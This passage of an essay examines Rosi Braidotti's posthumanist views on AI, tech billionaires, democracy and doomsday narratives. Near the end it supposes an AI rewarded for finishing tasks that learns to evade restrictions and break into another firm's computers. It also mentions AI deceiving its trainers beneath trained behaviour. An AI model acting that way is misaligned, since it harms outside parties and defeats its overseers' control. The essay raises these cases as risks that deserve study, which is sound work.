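In fact, Lovelock's argument is based on the environment. He expects electronic beings, which he calls cyborgs although they have no human parts, to design themselves, think thousands of times faster than we do, and regard us much as we regard plants. But they too will need a planet that does not overheat, and since living things help to cool the earth, the cyborgs will have a reason to keep them alive. Lovelock bases his hope on this shared interest, not on pity. His hope is open to doubt, because machines that clever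 might find another way to cool the planet, and might not need people even if they needed forests. Braidotti could also have objected that Lovelock says little about who will suffer in the meantime. But his idea that life and machines depend on the same planet resembles her own continuum of nature and technology.

Lovelock is not much of a transhumanist either. Thomas uses the word for people who advocate radical technological enhancement of humans, whereas Lovelock was predicting what would succeed us. Even so, Braidotti pairs him with Bostrom again in her text for the Berggruen Institute, where she complains of "overdoses of displaced optimism". The phrase suits Lovelock, who was cheerful about humans being replaced, but it is a strange description of Bostrom, who titled one of his chapters "Is the default outcome doom?"

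### Autonomy at the call centre

Drage asked where human autonomy lies when customer service agents work alongside chatbots, and whether feminists still need the idea at all. Braidotti said that posthuman feminists had "repurposed" autonomy, and that she could not say they had rejected it. She called the Enlightenment ideal of a rational person with a built-in moral compass noble and glorious. But she associated autonomy mainly with an English-speaking liberal tradition that runs from John Stuart Mill to Hillary Clinton, and said she did not feel at home in it. She objected to it, as she does to humanism, because it had left too many people out. She prefers Spinoza and Leibniz, and the Indigenous philosophies she was then reading, in which relations come before individuals and the first relation is to the earth.

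She illustrated this with Australia, where Aboriginal people have lived for some 70,000 years, by her figure, without exhausting the land, while white settlers have depleted it in little more than 200. The comparison is a good reason to take Indigenous knowledge of the land seriously. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, since a society of self-governing individuals could in principle look after its soil.

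Braidotti never returned to the customer service agent. Suppose the software suggests each reply and scores the agent on how often she uses its suggestions. One day it suggests refusing a refund that she believes the customer is owed. A relational ethicist can see people whom a narrow view of consent misses, such as the manager who set the target and the customer who doesn't know that a program is involved. But the agent also needs to be able to overrule the software without losing her job, which is autonomy in the ordinary sense. Braidotti allowed for this when she said that people have to deal with autonomy because it is built into the law. In an interview that Academia Europaea posted in January 2025, she praised the European Union for leading the way in regulating privacy and AI. European privacy law works largely by giving individuals rights, including the right to contest certain decisions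 that a machine has made about them, so the rules she praised depend on the liberal individual she wants to move beyond.

### Lectures, a chapter and a headline

The titles of Rosi Braidotti's later appearances in this period suggest that she was at least as occupied with feminism and fascism as with AI. The events page on her website lists a talk on posthuman feminism in Melbourne in March 2023, a Max Weber Lecture that May on how to live "the anti-fascist life", and an evening in Rotterdam with Donna Haraway in December.

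Drage and Mackereth, who now publishes as Kerry McInerney, turned their podcast into a book, *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism*. It came out in February 2024 and includes a chapter by Braidotti (2024), *Good Technology is Earthly*. The chapter's title answers the podcast's opening question more directly than Braidotti did in 2021, when she brought up the earth only while attacking Musk.

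On 27 May 2024 she gave a lecture in Cologne, *Posthumanism, Materialism, Affirmation* (Braidotti, 2024). In its announcement, the city's Academy of Media Arts (KHM, 2024) listed three challenges: environmental devastation, new technologies that redefine the human, and growing inequality, including unequal access to those technologies. It also wrote that transhumanism is becoming the "official ethos of capitalism". That wording is the academy's, but Braidotti had told Drage three years earlier that transhumanism was "the ethos of advanced capitalism". She soon went on to describe the movement as a danger to democracy.

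A week after Cologne, an Italian headline seemed to put her on the other side of the argument. The list of interviews on Rosi Braidotti's website gives it, under 2 June 2024, as "l'ottimismo degli algoritme 'Sarà la tecnologia a liberarci'", roughly "the optimism of algorithms: 'It will be technology that frees us'". The inner quotation marks attribute only the second half to her, and the list names neither the newspaper nor the interviewer, so it is uncertain whether she used those words. She could have said something similar. In 2021 she spoke of the "enormous, disruptive, revolutionary potential" of technologies that multiply the ways of having a gender, but added that the change was taking place in a world that still governs people by dividing them into men and women.

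## 2025 and 2026: Tech billionaires, democracy and the rejection of doomsday

In "Cosmic Bells", a short essay on the Future Relics site of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, Braidotti is much less cheerful about the owners of technology than she was in the Italian newspaper in June 2024. She begins with church bells, which she treats as one of humanity's earliest communication technologies. They carry their own code, and in wartime people melted them down to make cannons. A few paragraphs later, she turns to Elon Musk and the future of democracy.

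The essay is undated, and the space for her biography still contains dummy Latin text. It probably dates from 2025, because she cites a book from 2023 and the copyright notice on the Berggruen Institute's *Future Wunderkammer*, the online collection that includes the essay, runs to 2025. On 16 June 2025 she lectured at the American Academy in Rome (AAR), then talked with Claire Isabel Webb, who created the collection. AAR's announcement of the lecture, *Future Relics*, shares whole phrases with the essay, such as "bodies of metal encoded with signals". The lecture and the essay clearly come from the same work, but it is uncertain which came first. The announcement does not mention billionaires or democracy, so the audience in Rome may not have heard the political part.

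### Technofeudalism

Braidotti argues in the essay that transhumanists promise to perfect humanity but have helped a few companies gather a dangerous amount of wealth and power. She uses "technofeudalism", a word borrowed from the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, to describe the "existential threats" she thinks tech billionaires pose to democracy. People who write about AI usually reserve "existential" for threats to humanity's survival.

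Varoufakis uses the word in a more specific sense. In his 2023 book *Technofeudalism*, he argues that the owners of online platforms have replaced markets with private estates. When someone sells lamps through Amazon, for example, Amazon decides which shoppers see them and takes a share of every sale, much as a feudal lord took a share of the harvest. Varoufakis calls this income rent rather than profit, and concludes that capitalism is already dead.

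Braidotti can't easily follow him that far. She has said since 2014 that capitalism bends but does not break, and in "Cosmic Bells" she still writes about "cognitive capitalism". She seems to use the word for its image of lords and serfs, without accepting the economic argument behind it.

Her worry about democracy is reasonable on either theory. A few people who control what others see and buy, and who rent computing power to governments, can resist laws that voters want. The connection with transhumanism is weaker, because an owner with no interest in living for ever would gain the same power. Platforms grow because each new user makes them more useful to the next, and data centres cost so much that few companies can build them.

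Varoufakis's (2026) argument in *Can we escape AI slavery?* does not involve immortality. He agrees both with people who expect the AI bubble to burst and with those who expect AI to keep advancing. He thinks the left should tame the companies, whereas Braidotti gives that job to citizens in general.

### Who would decide

Braidotti wants people to decide "collectively and democratically" how to regulate the technologies they live with, rather than leave the choice of values to official institutions and corporations. She also rejects a single model of enhancement for everybody. Different communities could choose their own ways of becoming posthuman, and some "Earthlings", the name she gave her imaginary party in 2021, could vote to stay as they are and look after the planet. She thinks many Indigenous nations are already leading the way by controlling their own data and giving nature legal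 rights.

New Zealand has good examples, though she does not describe a case herself. In 2017 its parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. This took a statute, two guardians to speak for the river, and public money. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built its own speech recognition software for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings it collected. In both cases it was fairly clear who the community was and what it had a claim to.

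Braidotti recommends local, democratic decisions about technology, but these can conflict with the rights she wants to protect. Suppose a town votes against hormone treatment, and a trans woman who lives there loses a technology she needs. Braidotti would surely take the woman's side, since she writes that she is especially concerned to defend the rights of women, LGBTQ+ people, Indigenous, Black and colonised people, and non-humans. But then a court or a parliament must be able to overrule the town, and Braidotti does not say which one or on what grounds.

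The other difficulty is that a community can only refuse what it can keep out. A village can turn down brain implants, but not a language model that a company trains on another continent and that criminals use against the village's hospital. Somebody needs the authority to inspect the company and stop a release, probably a national government or several acting together. Braidotti says very little about such powers.

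Her most practical suggestion comes from the interview that Academia Europaea posted in January 2025, where she called for "ecological foot printing of digital technologies" and asked whether people need the most energy-hungry systems at all. A legislature could act on this fairly quickly by requiring companies to publish how much electricity and water each data centre uses. Citizens could then judge a system's environmental impact, but they would still need other information to judge what the system might do.

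### Planetary civics

On 19 February 2026 Braidotti discussed planetary civics on Australian radio, in ABC's *Can 'planetary civics' save us from techno-catastrophe?* (2026). Its producers promised a view of technology and climate change that was "positive without being blindly optimistic". She had used the phrase "planetary civics" a year earlier. Breakfasters' *Rosi Braidotti on Posthumanism and the Role of Philosophy* (2025), from a different station in Melbourne, advertised her conversation with the artist Patricia Piccinini as "Planetary Civics and Regenerative Futures".

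Planetary civics is also the name of a research programme at RMIT, the Melbourne university where she is a professor of practice. According to RMIT's *Planetary Civics Inquiry*, she works there on urban futures and posthuman philosophy. Civics normally means the rights and duties of citizens in a state. Planetary civics extends the idea to everyone on earth, since people share a climate and the internet even though they have no common government.

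In a podcast recorded around the same time, Braidotti came closest to saying what a planetary citizen would belong to. According to the podcast's producers, she presented European federalism as the only existing institutional attempt to give people a part in deciding what humans could become. They list the Ventotene Manifesto, which anti-fascist prisoners wrote on an Italian island in 1941 to call for a united Europe. The reference fits her view that technology and fascism are connected problems. The European Union is also a sobering model, because it took decades to build even among neighbours who had just fought a war and badly wanted to avoid another.

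She has had a chance to present these ideas to diplomats. In March 2025 she spoke at a workshop in the Swiss resort of Villars, at the invitation of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that brings scientists and governments together to discuss technologies up to 25 years ahead. Utrecht University lists her talk as *Policy Implications of Affirmative Ethics*. On 15 October she spoke in a plenary panel at the foundation's summit. Utrecht University's *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Summit* lists her contribution as "Affirmative Ethics and the New Humanities".

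GESDA's *Affirmative Ethics and the New Humanities* is a first-person essay, evidently by Braidotti, on the theme of that talk. She complains that Google and OpenAI have used AI for an old-fashioned purpose, automating labour, which now includes mental labour. She wants a "digital social democracy" with lifelong retraining, and asks the humanities to recover the technologies' "capacity to become anything, not just work machines bent on profit". Her social democratic proposal is familiar and quite workable, but her request to the humanities is harder to welcome without reservations, since many people who study AI risk worry about machines with the capacity to become anything.

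She was due to speak at the summit again on 14 and 15 October 2026 and to write for its catalogue, according to the *GESDA* entry on her website. In GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit*, the organisers asked what rules the world can still agree on as machines become "agents with real power over our lives". There seems to be no public account of her answer, or of "New Humanities. The Humanities in the 21st Century", which her website lists for 20 November 2026.

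### Silicon Valley and the far right

Braidotti also discussed fascism on the podcast in which she praised European federalism. The producers report that she traced a neo-fascist tradition from Alain de Benoist, the main thinker of the French New Right, through the Heritage Foundation in Washington and allied institutes in Budapest, to Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. She argued that the right did serious philosophical work while the left neglected its own best theorists. She connected this with what Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari called micro-fascism, the everyday attraction to power and humiliation that can exist without any fascist party.

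The producers wrongly credit Thiel with a doctoral dissertation on sacrifice and the French theorist René Girard, which they place at Yale in one passage and at "Stanford / Yale" in another. Thiel has no doctorate. He has a bachelor's degree in philosophy and a law degree, both from Stanford, where Girard taught and deeply influenced him. The mistake may be the producers' rather than Braidotti's.

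A 2009 essay Thiel wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is better evidence for her suspicion of him. In it he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. This shows that a powerful investor was losing faith in democracy, but not that he is a fascist, since libertarians have their own reasons for distrusting majorities. It shows even less about the thousands of other people who own or run technology companies.

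Braidotti discussed the billionaires again on Extrapolate with Rob Hof, in a 42-minute episode dated 28 April 2026. According to the producers' summary, she sees transhumanism as an attempt by tech oligarchs to replace democracy with "hierarchical, enslaved societies". A month earlier, Hof had interviewed James Hughes, a techno-progressive transhumanist. According to the notes for that episode, Hughes also complained of "fascist billionaires", but he thinks they hijacked a movement that he wants to reclaim for the left. If he is right, Braidotti keeps describing a potential ally as an enemy. Hughes might not want to be her ally, though, because he also thinks the academic left has become dangerously afraid of technology.

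### Is the doomsday story fake?

Late in her conversation with Hof, Braidotti made a plea to young people. According to the producers of Extrapolate with Rob Hof, she explained why the apocalyptic "doomsday" narrative is fake and why Generation Z has immense power to redesign the planet. They do not specify which doomsday she meant. Their timestamps give AI, Silicon Valley and democracy less than four and a half minutes in the middle of the conversation and place young people a quarter of an hour later, in a segment on predictions, so she may have been thinking of the climate as much as of AI. Since she often talks about mass extinction, she can hardly have meant that the dangers are imaginary.

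Her Geneva essay suggests what she meant. She contrasts "prophets of doom" with scholars who offer constructive criticism, and wants to dispel the "aura of historical ineluctability" around new technologies. In her view, nothing about the present course of events is inevitable. An eighteen-year-old who believes that machines will take over no matter what anyone does has no reason to vote or to study how the machines work, and the companies can carry on undisturbed.

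This is a good argument against fatalism, but most people who warn about AI are not fatalists. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the most pessimistic, agree with Braidotti that the future is open. They wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI.

Not all transhumanists believe in doomsday. Natasha Vita-More, who wrote the movement's manifesto in the early 1980s, called AI doomsday a myth on the same podcast in March 2026, according to its producers. In a series of lectures in 2025, Thiel himself attacked people who warn of AI catastrophe. Braidotti dismisses doomsday for quite different reasons, but a listener who hears only her claim that the story is fake could not tell her position from theirs.

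In the published texts of her interviews, nobody asks Braidotti directly whether AI could escape human control, and the producers of the 2026 broadcasts do not mention such a question. It may have come up in the recordings or on Italian television, but no answer from her is available in writing.

This is the question Braidotti most needs to address, because the danger from an AI system does not depend on what its owners believe about immortality or the perfect human. A company might only want to automate office work. If its engineers reward a system for finishing tasks, the system could learn that getting round a restriction is sometimes the quickest way to finish. It might then break into another firm's computers to get a file the task requires. Nobody would need transhumanist philosophy to explain the break-in, and more democratic owners could make the same mistake.

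Other people in her circles take the problem seriously. GESDA's *Planetarised Humanity*, the report of the Villars workshop where she spoke, uses her terms "post-human convergence" and "nomadic subjectivity". The participants also asked how to prevent AI from pursuing its goals in ways that do serious unintended harm. They expected AI to outdo humans in significant domains within ten years and thought people would need new ways to keep control. They criticised the European Union's AI Act, which Braidotti has praised, for treating AI as a finished product when designers keep changing it.

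Herman Cappelen goes further in GESDA's *Planetarised Humanity*, a companion piece in which he and other philosophers answer the foundation's questions. He warns that the goals of AI systems could conflict with ours, and that a breakdown in communication with a powerful autonomous system could be catastrophic. Hughes told Hof about the "Shoggoth problem", the worry that engineers who train an AI to behave like a person may only be hiding something deceptive underneath. The problem is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

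Braidotti has not replied to this objection in print, but one can reconstruct a reply from her other arguments. She could grant that a machine may be dangerous whatever its owner thinks, then ask how it became able to do harm. In the office example, somebody connected the system to the internet, chose the reward and decided how many people would watch. Competition may have rushed the engineers, and there might have been no regulator to stop them. On her relational view, the danger comes from that whole arrangement, so making the machine obedient would not remove it. An AI that did exactly what a billionaire wanted could still be a disaster for everyone else. The Villars participants made the related point that AI companies have set themselves up as the only people able to solve a problem they helped to create. Citizens who have no power over those companies cannot act on even a good warning.

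Braidotti's reply is strong on politics, but democracy cannot replace the technical work. The elected board of a public laboratory would still need to find out whether its AI system was deceiving it. Braidotti has no philosophical excuse for neglecting this problem. She has argued for years that non-human things have powers of their own and that humans do not stand above them, so she cannot dismiss the idea of a machine with its own direction, as a humanist who believes that only people really act might.

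She may also find it hard to reject something outright. In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), the critic Benjamin Noys attacked "affirmationism", his term for the habit among Continental theorists, including her teacher Deleuze, of valuing creation over negation. He argued that this leaves them badly placed to oppose capitalism, which is endlessly creative too. The debate continues among her friends. Daan Oostveen, a former student who has edited a book with her, gave a paper at a Paris conference on her work in January 2026. The programme, Institut ACTE's *Rhizome Rosi*, lists his subject as her affirmative ethics, "a contested proposal".

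Noys's criticism is not quite fair to Braidotti, who allows communities to refuse enhancement and has doubted whether cryptocurrency should exist. But if a system turned out to be too dangerous to build, somebody would have to forbid it to everyone, including communities that wanted it. In her proposals so far, Braidotti does not explain who could do that.
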